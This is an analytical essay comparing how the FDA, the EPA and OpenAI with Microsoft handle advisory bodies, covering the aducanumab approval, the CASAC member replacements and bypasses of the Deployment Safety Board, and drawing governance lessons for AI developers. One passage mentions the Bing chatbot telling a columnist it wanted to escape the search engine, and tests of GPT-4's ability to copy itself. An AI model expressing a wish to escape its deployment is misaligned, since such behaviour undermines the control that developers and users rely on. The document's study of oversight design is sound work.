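In its first question, the FDA asked the committee to ignore the failed trial. In its last, it asked for a judgment "in light of the understanding provided by" the exploratory analyses, which assumed that those analyses had provided some. Several members said that the wording was slanted. *What Did US FDA Do Wrong In Its Review Of Aducanumab?*, in the drug regulation trade publication Pink Sheet, reported that they called the FDA's analysis "terrifically one-sided". The committee did not give the answer that the wording invited, though it also had a dissenting review in front of it.

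The FDA chose the committee's questions, and the most important one was missing. The third vote was about whether the drug changed the biology of the disease, but the agency did not ask whether clearing amyloid plaque was likely to help patients. Billy Dunn, the director of the FDA's neuroscience office, told the meeting that the agency was not using amyloid as a surrogate for efficacy.

### Approval on a different ground

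A surrogate is a measurement used in place of a benefit patients would notice, such as tumour shrinkage instead of longer survival. Under a procedure called accelerated approval, the FDA can approve a drug for a serious disease if its effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict such a benefit. The company must then run another trial to confirm the benefit.

For nine months the FDA considered aducanumab for ordinary approval. On 7 April 2021 an internal council of senior officials responded unfavourably to that plan. Less than three weeks later the head of the FDA's drug centre held a meeting on accelerated approval, with the reduction in amyloid plaque as the surrogate for clinical benefit. Most of the senior officials there supported it. The director of the biostatistics office dissented, arguing that the evidence did not justify approval of any kind. The FDA told Biogen of the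 new plan on 28 April and approved the drug on 7 June, without consulting the advisory committee on accelerated approval or returning to the council. The FDA's 2018 guidance, still in force, described the evidence for using amyloid as a surrogate as not sufficiently reliable.

On the day of the approval, Dunn (2021) explained the decision to the committee's chair in the memorandum *Accelerated Approval of Aducanumab NDA for Alzheimer's disease*. Dunn confirmed the final vote of 10 against and 1 uncertain, and acknowledged that the committee had not directly discussed accelerated approval. Dunn argued that this route exists for drugs whose benefit remains uncertain, and that the evidence on plaque was substantial.

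The FDA's decision was closer to a bypass of the committee than an override. The committee had said that Study 302 could not serve as primary evidence of a benefit to patients, and the FDA did not grant ordinary approval, which would have required such a benefit. It also published a reason for its decision. The approval depended on whether less plaque meant slower decline, and the FDA never asked the committee about that, although the law did not oblige it to.

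The FDA later told congressional staff that it had also relied on trials of two similar drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, and that some of those data were not available at the time of the November meeting. The new evidence was a good reason for the agency to change its mind, but also to reconvene the committee. Another reason to reconvene was the agency's internal review, finished eight days before the approval, which had concluded that the joint briefing document was inappropriate when FDA offices disagreed so much.

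### After the approval

Three members of the committee resigned. One of them, Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School, wrote that the approval was probably the worst drug approval decision in recent US history. The first label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, though the trials had enrolled only people at an early stage. The FDA narrowed the label a month later. Biogen set the price at $56,000 a year and later halved it. Several large medical centres declined to offer the drug, and Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, restricted coverage to patients in approved studies. In 2021 Biogen earned $3 million from the drug, which it had thought might bring in up to $18 billion a year. In 2024 it announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end the trial meant to confirm the drug's benefit.

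Congressional investigators concluded that the review was full of irregularities and that the FDA had failed to keep proper records of its dealings with Biogen. The HHS Office of Inspector General found only five meetings on file for the year of joint analysis, although the investigators had counted at least 40.

To see whether aducanumab was typical, the inspector general also examined 24 drugs that had received accelerated approval, including aducanumab. Two of the others raised similar concerns. One was eteplirsen, a treatment for a fatal muscle disease. Its advisory committee voted 8 to 6 that the evidence on the surrogate was insufficient, and the FDA's review team agreed, but the head of the drug centre approved it anyway in 2016. The FDA later approved three similar drugs on the same surrogate. A reviewer of one of them doubted that the evidence met the standard but felt bound by the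 earlier approvals.

### How often the FDA disagrees with its advisers

Disagreement is uncommon. The largest recent count, by Daval, Teng and colleagues (2023), in *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, covers 409 meetings from 2010 to 2021. The FDA's actions matched 262 of the 298 votes that could be compared, or 88 percent. (Kesselheim is one of the study's four authors.) For new drugs, the pattern depends on how long one waits:

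| Committee's vote on a new drug | Approved within a year | Approved by November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| In favour | 127 of 149 (85 percent) | 142 of 147 (97 percent) |
| Against | 8 of 66 (12 percent) | 20 of 60 (33 percent) |

The second column leaves out votes replaced by a later vote on the same drug. The 33 percent may overstate how often the FDA defied its committees, because many of these approvals came years after the vote, when companies may have had new data. The 12 percent is the better comparison for aducanumab, which the FDA approved seven months after the vote.

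An earlier study, *Association Between Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committee Recommendations and Agency Actions* (Zhang, Schwartz and Ross, 2019), appears to show the opposite. It examined 376 meetings from 2008 to 2015 and found that the FDA departed from the committee's advice in 22 percent of them. RAPS reported that the FDA was more restrictive than the committee in three-quarters of those cases. But the study followed each decision for only a year, and the figures from Daval and colleagues look similar at that point, when 22 favourable votes had not led to approval and 8 unfavourable votes had. Over a short period, then, the FDA is usually more cautious than its committees when they disagree, but often because it is slower to approve.

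The two studies conflict on safety measures such as new warnings. BioWorld reported that the FDA departed from 48 percent of safety votes in the earlier study, whereas Daval and colleagues found disagreement in only 3 of 26. With so few votes, neither figure is strong evidence on its own.

Smaller studies found a similar pattern. Chaudhry and colleagues found that the FDA followed 85 percent of committee recommendations from 2017 to 2021. According to Citeline's *Advisory Committee Disagreement With US FDA On Approval Decisions*, a study of drugs, biologics and devices by the consultancy 3D Communications found only six approvals after a negative vote between 2017 and 2022.

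A high agreement rate does not prove that the committees are influential. Daval and colleagues point out that the rate would be high if the advisers persuaded the FDA, but also if they predicted what the FDA already intended to do, or if the agency arranged meetings to favour the result it wanted.

### Whether the regulator should have the last word

There are good reasons to let the FDA disagree with its advisory committees. A committee meets for a day and answers the questions it receives, whereas the agency can request more data and wait for them. The FDA also has to answer to Congress and the courts for the result. Part of the decision is a policy question about how much uncertainty people with a fatal disease should be allowed to accept, and experts in trial design have no special authority over that. Most of the patients and caregivers who spoke at the aducanumab meeting wanted the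 drug, according to Pink Sheet. Overrides also don't always favour companies. The FDA asked for the withdrawal of two uses of the cancer drug atezolizumab after its advisers had voted to keep them.

Some critics think the committee itself was at fault. Dickson, Hennessey and colleagues, who work for a statistics consultancy, argue in *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer’s disease space* (2023) that the wide gap between the FDA's clinical and statistical reviews polarized the meeting and hindered a fair evaluation. The neuroscience office had known about the disagreement for a year, but in October 2020 its director decided there was no time to resolve it without postponing the meeting. Later events gave the FDA's theory some support. Lecanemab, which also clears plaque, won ordinary approval in 2023 after a trial confirmed its benefit, and donanemab won it in 2024. But those results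 cannot show that aducanumab works, and Biogen abandoned the trial that might have shown this.

A regulator can still decide against a public committee vote, but it faces greater consequences for doing so. Anyone could read "10 against, 1 uncertain" without understanding the statistics, and the resignations and the congressional investigation followed within weeks of the approval. A vote can also help an agency take an unpopular step. When the maker of Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, refused to withdraw it, a committee voted 14 to 1 for withdrawal, and the FDA cited the vote when it withdrew the drug's approval.

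### Asking less often

An agency can avoid the consequences of a public vote by not holding one. The FDA held 50 drug committee meetings in 2012 and 18 in 2021. Craven (2022) reported in *FDA's use of adcomms prior to drug approval decreased* that the share of newly approved drugs that had gone to a committee before approval fell from 59 percent in 2011 to 6 percent in 2021. The agency has evidently not been much deterred by having to give written reasons when it does not refer a new drug, a requirement described in Public Citizen's *Outrage of the Month*. Public Citizen is the consumer group whose complaints led to the FDA's internal review of aducanumab.

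A 2026 review, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, interprets the decline as strategic and suggests that the FDA avoids reconvening committees before controversial reversals to escape scrutiny. This interpretation goes further than the evidence the review cites. Daval and colleagues also mention the cost of meetings and the pandemic, and most of the decline came before the aducanumab dispute.

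In 2025 George Tidmarsh, who headed the FDA's drug centre for part of that year, said that the agency hoped to move away from panels that vote on individual drugs. The agency also invited experts to discuss broader subjects, such as talc and hormone treatment for menopause, outside its standing committees. The HHS inspector general had recommended that the FDA define when its internal council on accelerated approval must review a drug. The FDA disagreed, and the inspector general closed the recommendation as unimplemented in May 2026. The inspector general closed a second recommendation, on keeping records of meetings with companies, as implemented.

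### Votes and questions inside a company

Executives at an AI developer can reject a safety board's advice, as the FDA can reject its committees' advice, if the board is only advisory, like OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. But the executives can usually do so without anyone outside the company knowing. A company that wanted to discourage them from overruling the board could record how each member voted and send the count to the directors' committee, along with the chief executive's written reasons for disagreeing. Publishing both after the release would be closer to the FDA's practice, though members might then vote with their reputations in mind.

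The wording of the question is easier to protect. Suppose executives in the invented cyberattack case had asked the advisory group whether the safeguards were sufficient, assuming the expanded monitoring worked. The group could honestly have said yes, but the answer would have been useless because the two analysts disagreed about whether the monitoring would work. A board could insist on a standing final question that executives cannot reword: should the company release this model, with these safeguards, on the evidence it has now? It could also require executives to return to the board whenever they change their grounds for a release. The FDA had almost six weeks between telling Biogen about accelerated approval and granting it, enough time for another committee meeting.

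The joint briefing document played down the statisticians' objections, but the committee still heard them because Massie, a statistician, explained them at the meeting. An even simpler measure for AI labs could be to give evaluators who disagree with a risk report the same right to address the board, with slides that no manager has edited.

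## The EPA's air-quality science advisers

The FDA can reject its advisers' votes if it is willing to face the criticism. The EPA administrator also makes the final decision on air pollution limits, but the law requires a written explanation of any important departure from the scientific committee's advice, and a court can send the limit back to the agency if the explanation is inadequate. The administrator also appoints the committee, which weakens this arrangement. Since 2017, three consecutive administrations have replaced most or all of its members.

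### The duty to explain

The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC), which Congress created in 1977, reviews the science behind national limits for six common pollutants. By law it has seven members, including a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency. The EPA administrator chooses them, as the Congressional Research Service's *Air Quality Standards and Sound Science* notes.

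EPA staff first summarize the research on a pollutant in a long assessment. The committee examines it and recommends whether to change the limit. The administrator then proposes a limit, takes public comments and issues a final rule. A full review must take place every five years. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that hears challenges to these limits, set out the administrator's duties in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026). The main limit for each pollutant must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety", regardless of cost. If the rule "differs in any important respect" from the committee's recommendations, the administrator must publish the reasons.

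Courts have enforced this duty. In 2006 the EPA kept its annual limit for fine particles (PM2.5, at most 2.5 micrometres across) at 15 micrograms per cubic metre of air, although CASAC had recommended 13 to 14. Research links these particles to heart attacks and worse asthma. In *American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009), the D.C. Circuit sent the limit back because the agency had not adequately explained how it would protect public health. The EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012.

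The duty is weaker when the advice is partly policy. In *State of Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), the same court upheld a health limit for ozone that was looser than the committee wanted. The committee had not made clear whether its recommendation rested on the science or on its own view of how much risk was acceptable, and the judges deferred to the administrator on acceptable risk. Advisers who want their findings to bind a decision-maker therefore have good reason to separate them from their policy preferences, even if the boundary is blurred in practice.

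### The ban on grant holders

On 31 October 2017 Scott Pruitt, then the EPA administrator, barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from serving on the agency's 22 advisory committees. The agency said in *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017) that it wanted advisers free of anything that might interfere with their objectivity. The agency calculated that members of three major panels had received about $77 million in grants over three years while serving, according to The Daily Signal's *EPA Chief Scott Pruitt Bars Government-Funded Science Advisers From Panels*. Pruitt also wanted more varied committees, with regular turnover and more members from state, tribal and local governments and from regions that had supplied few.

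The EPA already had a remedy for the worry about grants, which was reasonable in principle because people hesitate to criticize whoever funds them. Members had to sit out discussions of their own research, and the public minutes recorded each recusal, as the federal judge Cote (2020) recounts in *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*. The EPA also told staff in its own handbook that winning a competitive, peer-reviewed grant should generally raise no question about a scientist's independence on other projects. Former officials added that the competition is stiff enough that the winners are likely to be leaders in their fields, according to the Emmett Clinic's *Courts Strike Down EPA Advisory Committee Directive* (2020). The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Scott Pruitt Deals Yet Another Blow to Independent Science Advice* responded to the call for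 variety by saying that the charter of another EPA committee, the Science Advisory Board, defined balance as a range of expertise.

The ban was also uneven. Employees of state, tribal and local agencies could keep their grants, and Pruitt set no matching limit on people who worked for the industries the EPA regulates. Peter Adams, a chemical engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, served on a panel of specialists that helped CASAC review particulate matter. In March 2018 the EPA made Adams choose between an EPA grant and the panel seat. Adams kept the grant, and the agency ended the appointment.

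Scientists and campaign groups sued in three courts. Two ruled for the EPA, concluding that they had no power to review the ban, according to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program. Appeals courts reversed both decisions in 2020. In the third court, Cote ruled against the agency on 10 February 2020 and struck down the ban on 15 April. On 21 April, the D.C. Circuit found that the EPA had not rationally addressed its own earlier conclusion that grant holders could give unbiased advice, according to Justia's summary of *Physicians for Social Responsibility v. Wheeler* (2020).

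The victory came too late to affect the review of fine particles, because CASAC had already delivered its advice in December 2019. Cote's order also did not require the EPA to reopen any committee's membership, as the National Law Review's *Three Strikes and the EPA's Scientist Advisory Committees Directive May Be Out* points out.

### The panel that met without the EPA

CASAC's seven members cannot cover all the research on a pollutant, which runs from atmospheric chemistry to epidemiology, so the EPA had long added specialist panels like the one Adams left. In October 2018 Andrew Wheeler, then the acting administrator, disbanded the particulate-matter panel and left the work to CASAC alone. The EPA wanted to finish the review by the end of 2020, and the law required it to consult CASAC but not a panel.

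The committee objected in an April 2019 letter to Wheeler, saying that the evidence required more expertise than its members, or any seven people, had. It asked for the old panel or a similar one. The admission was unusual, and hard to dismiss as partisan because the administration had chosen the members itself. Wheeler instead appointed a pool of consultants whom members could question in writing. Written answers can fill gaps that members have noticed, but they are less useful for gaps that nobody on the committee knows about, which a specialist in the room might have pointed out.

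On 10 and 11 October 2019, a year after the dismissal, former members of the panel met near Washington as the Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel. Christopher Frey, an environmental engineer who had once chaired CASAC, led the meeting, and the Union of Concerned Scientists hosted it. The EPA publishes its draft assessments, so the group could review the same documents as the official committee. They took public comments and sent their conclusions to Wheeler. They found that the existing limits did not protect public health, and recommended lowering the annual limit from 12 µg/m³ to between 8 and 10, and the daily limit from 35 to between 25 and 30.

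An advocacy group's sponsorship gave opponents a reason to discount the result, though the EPA had earlier picked the panel's members for the job. The larger problem was that the dismissed scientists now had only the legal status of public commenters on a rule, whereas Wheeler had to explain departures from CASAC's recommendations.

CASAC was split. Some members thought it was still too uncertain whether fine particles caused deaths and serious illness at the levels in question. Others pointed to studies that found harm in places where the air already met the limit. In December 2020 Wheeler kept the limit at 12, for reasons that the D.C. Circuit said followed the first group's views. Because the committee was divided, he could leave the limit unchanged and still have the support of some advisers.

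### New members and a lower limit

Michael Regan, the administrator under President Biden, dismissed the whole committee in 2021 to "reverse deficiencies" in the previous administration's appointments, according to E&E News' *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*. He didn't need a stronger reason, because under federal regulations advisers serve at the pleasure of whoever appoints them unless a statute or similar authority provides otherwise. Pruitt's ban had failed in court because it was a general policy that contradicted the agency's earlier findings. Dismissing the whole committee is more drastic than such a ban, but it gives a judge less to examine.

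Two of the dismissed members were among the new seven, as The Hill's *EPA announces new clean air advisors after firing Trump appointees* reported. The new chair, the biostatistician Lianne Sheppard, had served on the unofficial panel. Regan also restored a specialist panel for particulate matter, and EPA staff added recent studies to the scientific assessment. This time CASAC agreed unanimously that 12 µg/m³ was too high. A majority recommended 8 to 10, the same range as the unofficial panel, and a minority recommended 10 to 11. In March 2024 the EPA set the annual limit at 9.

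Regan and Wheeler had read the studies differently. Each study reported the average pollution level in the places it covered. Wheeler gave weight to the average of those averages, 13.5 µg/m³, which was above the existing limit. Regan took the lowest average in the key American studies, 9.3, and set the limit slightly below it. Suppose three studies find harm at average levels of 10, 13 and 17. Wheeler's method gives about 13.3 and would keep a limit of 12, while Regan's would set the limit below 10. Wheeler's method allows pollution at levels where some studies have found harm, but Regan's can make a national limit depend on one study, which may be wrong. Scientists can judge how reliable each study is, but the choice between the methods also depends on which mistake seems worse.

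It is hard to tell how much of the committee's change of mind came from new evidence and how much from new members. The D.C. Circuit noted that, of the two members who served on both committees, one had earlier supported 12 but now found it inadequate in light of the newer research. That is evidence that the result didn't depend only on who appointed the members, but it is one person, and the other five members were new.

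A majority of the new committee also recommended lowering the daily limit to between 25 and 30 µg/m³, but Regan kept it at 35. He had to publish his reasons, which included the effect that a tighter annual limit would have on daily levels. Administrators must explain such disagreements even when they have chosen sympathetic advisers.

### The replacements of 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, days into President Trump's second term, the EPA dismissed the committee again. Two months later, the agency said it had wanted to reverse the politicization of its advisory bodies under Biden. The seats stayed empty for more than a year, although there were 64 nominees for the seven places by July 2025 (Reilly, 2025, *Zeldin to choose new slate of air advisers*).

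The administrator, Lee Zeldin, named the new members on 9 March 2026, according to EPA's *Administrator Zeldin Announces Selection of Members to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory* (2026). The consultant Tony Cox, who had led the committee during the 2019 review, returned as chair. The others are two state officials, from Indiana and Texas, employees of the steelmaker Nucor and of Orion Engineered Carbons, a retina surgeon, and Stanley Young of the firm CGStat. Zeldin promised rigorous and independent advice and said the state officials would give the EPA's state partners a stronger voice.

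Reilly and Guillén (2026) reported in *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel* that the new committee has no academic researchers, although many were nominated. Academics usually make up most of the committee. The National Association of Scholars' *NAS Welcomes EPA Appointments to the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee* praised Cox and Young as eminent and acknowledged that both have ties to the association. It also called Young's removal from the Science Advisory Board in 2021 "of little precedent and dubious legality".

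State regulators and industry scientists know things that professors may not, such as how monitors perform in the field. The argument for variety would support a committee that mixed all three groups, but it doesn't support leaving out all academic researchers, especially when the same administrator appointed 21 academics among 37 new members of the Science Advisory Board (Bloomberg Tax, *EPA Chief Zeldin Names New Members of Science Advisory Board*, 2026).

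### The 2024 limit in court

Replacing the advisers did not remove the limit they had helped to set. Industry groups and a coalition of states had challenged it in 2024, and the EPA at first defended it. In November 2025 the agency changed sides and asked the D.C. Circuit to strike it down. Vargas (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard*, interprets this as a way to avoid the ordinary process for changing a rule, which would have required the agency to publish a proposal, take comments, and justify any departure from the committee's advice.

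The court unanimously refused on 26 June 2026. The judges rejected the EPA's arguments that Regan should have reviewed all the science again before changing a limit ahead of schedule, and that he should have considered the cost. They found his reasons for departing from Wheeler's decision in the published rule: new studies, a different weighing of the old ones, and CASAC's unanimous view that 12 was inadequate. They also noted that the states that accused Regan of improper motives had not accused the committee of any. The judges held only that Regan had given adequate reasons for choosing 9, not that it was the only defensible number.

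The record thus helped to protect a decision that the agency no longer wanted to defend, but it could not force the agency to carry it out. States and environmental groups had already sued the EPA for failing to identify the areas where the air exceeds the new limit, which it must do before states plan how to clean the air. On 28 August, business groups and 25 states asked the Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *EPA Rule Revising PM NAAQS* (2026).

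Administrators may keep replacing CASAC's members partly because courts respect the committee. Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) calls agreement with the committee both necessary and sufficient for a rule to survive in court. The ozone ruling shows that this is an exaggeration, but a friendly committee is clearly worth having. The article also suggests that judges may trust the committee less if the replacements continue, which would gradually make capturing it less useful.

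### Who chooses a company's advisers

A duty to consult advisers means little when the decision-maker chooses them, and that control can also defeat a duty to explain departures from their advice. If the chief executive in the invented cyberattack case had picked only advisers who trusted the company's monitoring, they would have recommended release, and the chief executive would have had nothing to explain.

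A company that requires written reasons for overriding its advisers should therefore also require them for removing advisers, and give someone other than the chief executive a say in both. Fixed terms and a rule that the directors must approve any dismissal would help. Anthropic has separated the powers to override and remove at a higher level, by letting the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust appoint a majority of its directors. The written reasons must also reach someone who can act on them. The EPA's explanations matter because a court can overturn an air-quality limit that the agency hasn't explained well, and inside a company only the directors are likely to have similar power.

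Advisers dismissed by an AI developer could not easily do what the particulate-matter panel did, because they would lose access to the model and to most of the evidence about it. A right to send the directors a final report before leaving would preserve some of what they knew. Members who stay could follow CASAC's example from April 2019 and tell the directors in writing when they lack the expertise to assess the evidence.

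## OpenAI and Microsoft's joint Deployment Safety Board

The Deployment Safety Board was a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft, which had invested heavily in OpenAI and supplied its computing power. The board reviewed powerful models before either company released them. OpenAI's best-documented disputes about its early safety reviews were over whether anyone had to consult the reviewers. By comparison, an EPA administrator can replace the agency's air-quality advisers but still has to consult them. Much of what outsiders know about the board's work comes from former employees and from *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its nonprofit mission.

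### Two companies and one approval

Both companies described the board in October 2023, in statements for a UK government summit on AI safety. Microsoft (2023) said the board's processes began in 2021. The companies had agreed on capability thresholds that triggered a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff documented for the board how they had identified, measured and reduced the risks, including through adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. Microsoft then ran its own safety review of the finished product, because a product can have safeguards that the model alone lacks.

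On paper, the board had authority over deployment decisions. OpenAI (2023) wrote that the board "approves decisions by either party to deploy models above a certain capability threshold". It had no say over which models to train. OpenAI called GPT-4 the first model to qualify for review.

Neither description names the board's members or explains what happened if the two companies disagreed. The board's history is also unclear. A Microsoft spokesman, Frank Shaw, later said that "a predecessor to the safety board" had approved the first product to use GPT-4, in early 2023, but OpenAI said the board itself had reviewed GPT-4. Perhaps a joint process existed from 2021 and took its final form later.

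The joint board was closer to double accountability than an ordinary internal committee is, because each company had a partner that could object. It somewhat resembled the Health Effects Institute, which the EPA and the car industry funded equally. But the EPA and the car industry wanted different things from the research, while OpenAI and Microsoft both stood to gain from releases. They did disagree about timing. According to Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which summarized a Wall Street Journal report, OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building a Bing chatbot on an unreleased version of GPT-4, and Microsoft went ahead.

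Microsoft also had the means to bypass the board. OpenAI gave the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its most powerful models only to Microsoft, which could therefore run them without OpenAI's help.

### The Bing test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of its search engine, Bing, in India. Some OpenAI employees believed that this version used GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told the New York Times in June 2024 that he had heard Microsoft did not get the safety board's approval before the test. He said the board found out from reports that Bing was behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

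Microsoft denied this at first. In the original version of the article, which the NZ Herald carried, Shaw said the Indian tests had not used any OpenAI model. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* cited the denial and said readers would probably find the allegations disappointing. Microsoft then reversed itself. The updated article, which JL (2024) reposted, quotes Shaw as saying that Bing had run "a small flight" (a limited trial) that mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4. Shaw confirmed that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand and said they received approval later.

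The incident was therefore a bypass of the board, and it came to light largely because Kokotajlo was prepared to lose about $1.7 million in equity to be free to speak. He had refused to sign OpenAI's standard agreement not to criticize the company after leaving. OpenAI later said that it would drop the clause and had never taken back anyone's vested equity.

In May 2026, Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, told the jury in *Musk v. Altman* about the test. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not pose a huge risk, but that OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful". Under cross-examination, she agreed that OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI company, xAI, though she called this a "speculative opinion".

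### A small risk and a bad precedent

Campbell was probably right about the risk, although that is easier to say in hindsight. Before GPT-4's public release, outside cybersecurity experts found it poor at building working attacks, and the Alignment Research Center found that early versions could not effectively copy themselves and gather resources. The known harm in India was that the chatbot was unpleasant to users. Fortune (2023) reported that they seemed to have encountered its darker side months before that behavior became famous. Even that may have had nothing to do with GPT-4, since Microsoft told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020 using "earlier models".

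A review might not have prevented the strange behaviour. Microsoft launched the new Bing in early 2023 with the approval Shaw described, and the chatbot soon told New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine.

The precedent was more serious. Companies need a review before release because they do not yet know which models are dangerous, and a company that skips the review when it thinks a model is safe has made the board's decision itself. Suppose 2 out of every 100 models are dangerous, and a product team recognizes one of them and sends only that one to the board. Of the 99 models that skip review, 98 are harmless, so nearly every bypass will look in hindsight like a missed formality, even though half of the dangerous models were released without a review.

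Microsoft could reply that small trials are a sensible way to learn about a model, and it lists gradual release among its safety measures for Bing. A board might reasonably exempt such trials or approve them within a day. But it should make that decision in advance, and in the Indian case the approval came afterwards. If Kokotajlo is right that the board did nothing when it found out, Microsoft lost nothing by skipping the review, and both companies had reason to think they could ask for approval later.

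### Who decides that a model needs no review

The other dispute took place within OpenAI. Mira Murati, its former chief technology officer, testified in a video deposition that the court saw on 6 May 2026. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026), she said that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told her that the legal department had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had been telling the truth, she said "no". *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* reports that The New Yorker identified the model as GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4.

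Murati had checked with Jason Kwon, who was OpenAI's general counsel at the time. AI Directory reports that Kwon's account did not match Altman's, and that Murati made sure the model went through the safety board anyway.

Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, made the more damaging claim that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one, according to Piedmont Exedra. Molo put this to David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance paid by Musk's side, who said that a board of directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. But Schizer was assuming Molo's facts, and Murati's account contradicts the most important one. If she is right, this was at most an attempt to bypass the review, and it failed because she checked.

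There are also innocent explanations. Altman may have misunderstood the lawyers. GPT-4 Turbo was a new version of a model the board had already reviewed, so someone could have argued in good faith that it did not need another review. Murati described her criticism of Altman as a matter of management. Altman's reported replies in court were general. He said he did not think he had misled people he did business with, and Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* quotes him as calling himself "an honest and trustworthy businessperson".

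Whoever is right, if a board reviews only models above a threshold, an executive who can declare a model exempt never has to overrule the board. Lawyers can interpret an agreement between two companies, but whether a new version is different enough to need testing is a technical question. It would be safer to let only the board waive a review, and to require it to do so in writing. Murati could then have looked for the waiver instead of comparing what two colleagues remembered.

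### What the directors were not told

OpenAI's nonprofit board of directors had authority over the whole company but depended on executives for information. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* summarizes several failures to inform the directors, as described by Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, who interviewed dozens of insiders. In the winter of 2022, Altman told the directors that the joint safety board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Director Helen Toner later learned that the safety board had approved only one. Altman also did not tell the directors about the test in India. On a separate matter, they were surprised to learn that he personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund.

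Tasha McCauley, another former director, testified about resistance to oversight, lies, and concerns from senior executives. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", she said. Jurors also heard from Toner, Fortune (2026) reported. While cross-examining Altman, Molo cited Toner among the witnesses who had accused Altman of dishonesty, including about safety processes. KTVU's *Live updates* records this exchange and the judge's instruction that lawyers' questions and statements are not facts. Altman told the court that he had not been trying to deceive the directors and felt bad about the "misunderstandings". He acknowledged a breakdown of trust and "a big difference of opinion".

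If Hagey's account is correct, the directors lacked information that the safety board could easily have given them by sending them every decision directly, without going through the chief executive. A one-line notice that the board had approved one of three enhancements would have exposed the discrepancy at once.

### The dismissal of November 2023

On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Lawfare lists hiring and firing the chief executive among the nonprofit board's powers, "at least in theory". Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, uses the episode to distinguish a legal right to intervene from the ability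 to do it.

The directors could fire Altman, but they could not make employees stay or investors keep funding the company. By the next day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were pitching a new AI company to investors and discussing which colleagues to bring along, according to press reports collected by Fortune (2023). Staff therefore had somewhere to go. Many also held equity, in some cases worth millions of dollars, which may have made them less willing to risk the company's collapse. McCauley testified that the directors heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to tell them there had been an "evil coup". Threatening to resign is one of the few sanctions technical staff have against executives, and in this case it helped Altman get his job back.

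The directors made things worse by explaining so little. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, soon told employees in a memo that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in communication and had nothing to do with malfeasance or the company's financial, business, safety or security practices. Employees who might have cared about the test in India or the misreported approvals had no reason to connect them with the dismissal. A fuller statement would have given staff something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman, though it might not have changed the outcome.

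An independent review later found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, had prompted the decision. Safety may still have been involved. According to Hagey and McCauley, the directors complained that they could not rely on what the chief executive told them, and some of what he told them was about safety reviews.

### How the lawsuit ended

The court did not rule on any of these accounts. On 18 May 2026 a nine-member jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had filed his claims too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the case. Musk said he would appeal.

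Both sides had reasons to select their evidence. Musk owned a competitor, and OpenAI argued that the lawsuit was mainly an attempt to undermine it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Zico Kolter, an OpenAI director, testified for the company that in his experience it had not put profit before safety, but he had joined the board only in August 2024, after both incidents. Microsoft admitted the test in India against its own interest, so that evidence does not depend on any witness's credibility. The GPT-4 Turbo allegation depends heavily on Murati's credibility, which the jurors never had to judge.

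## OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and Safety and Security Committee

Better rules might have prevented two of the problems with OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft. Executives could treat a model as exempt from review, and the directors depended on the chief executive to tell them the results. OpenAI's own system partly addresses the first problem and does less to address the second. The senior staff on the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) make a recommendation, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the directors on the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) oversee the process and can stop a release.

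The SAG works under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. The framework covers three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research itself. Each has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. A model at the High threshold makes an existing route to severe harm much more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold opens a new route to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

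### From test results to a recommendation

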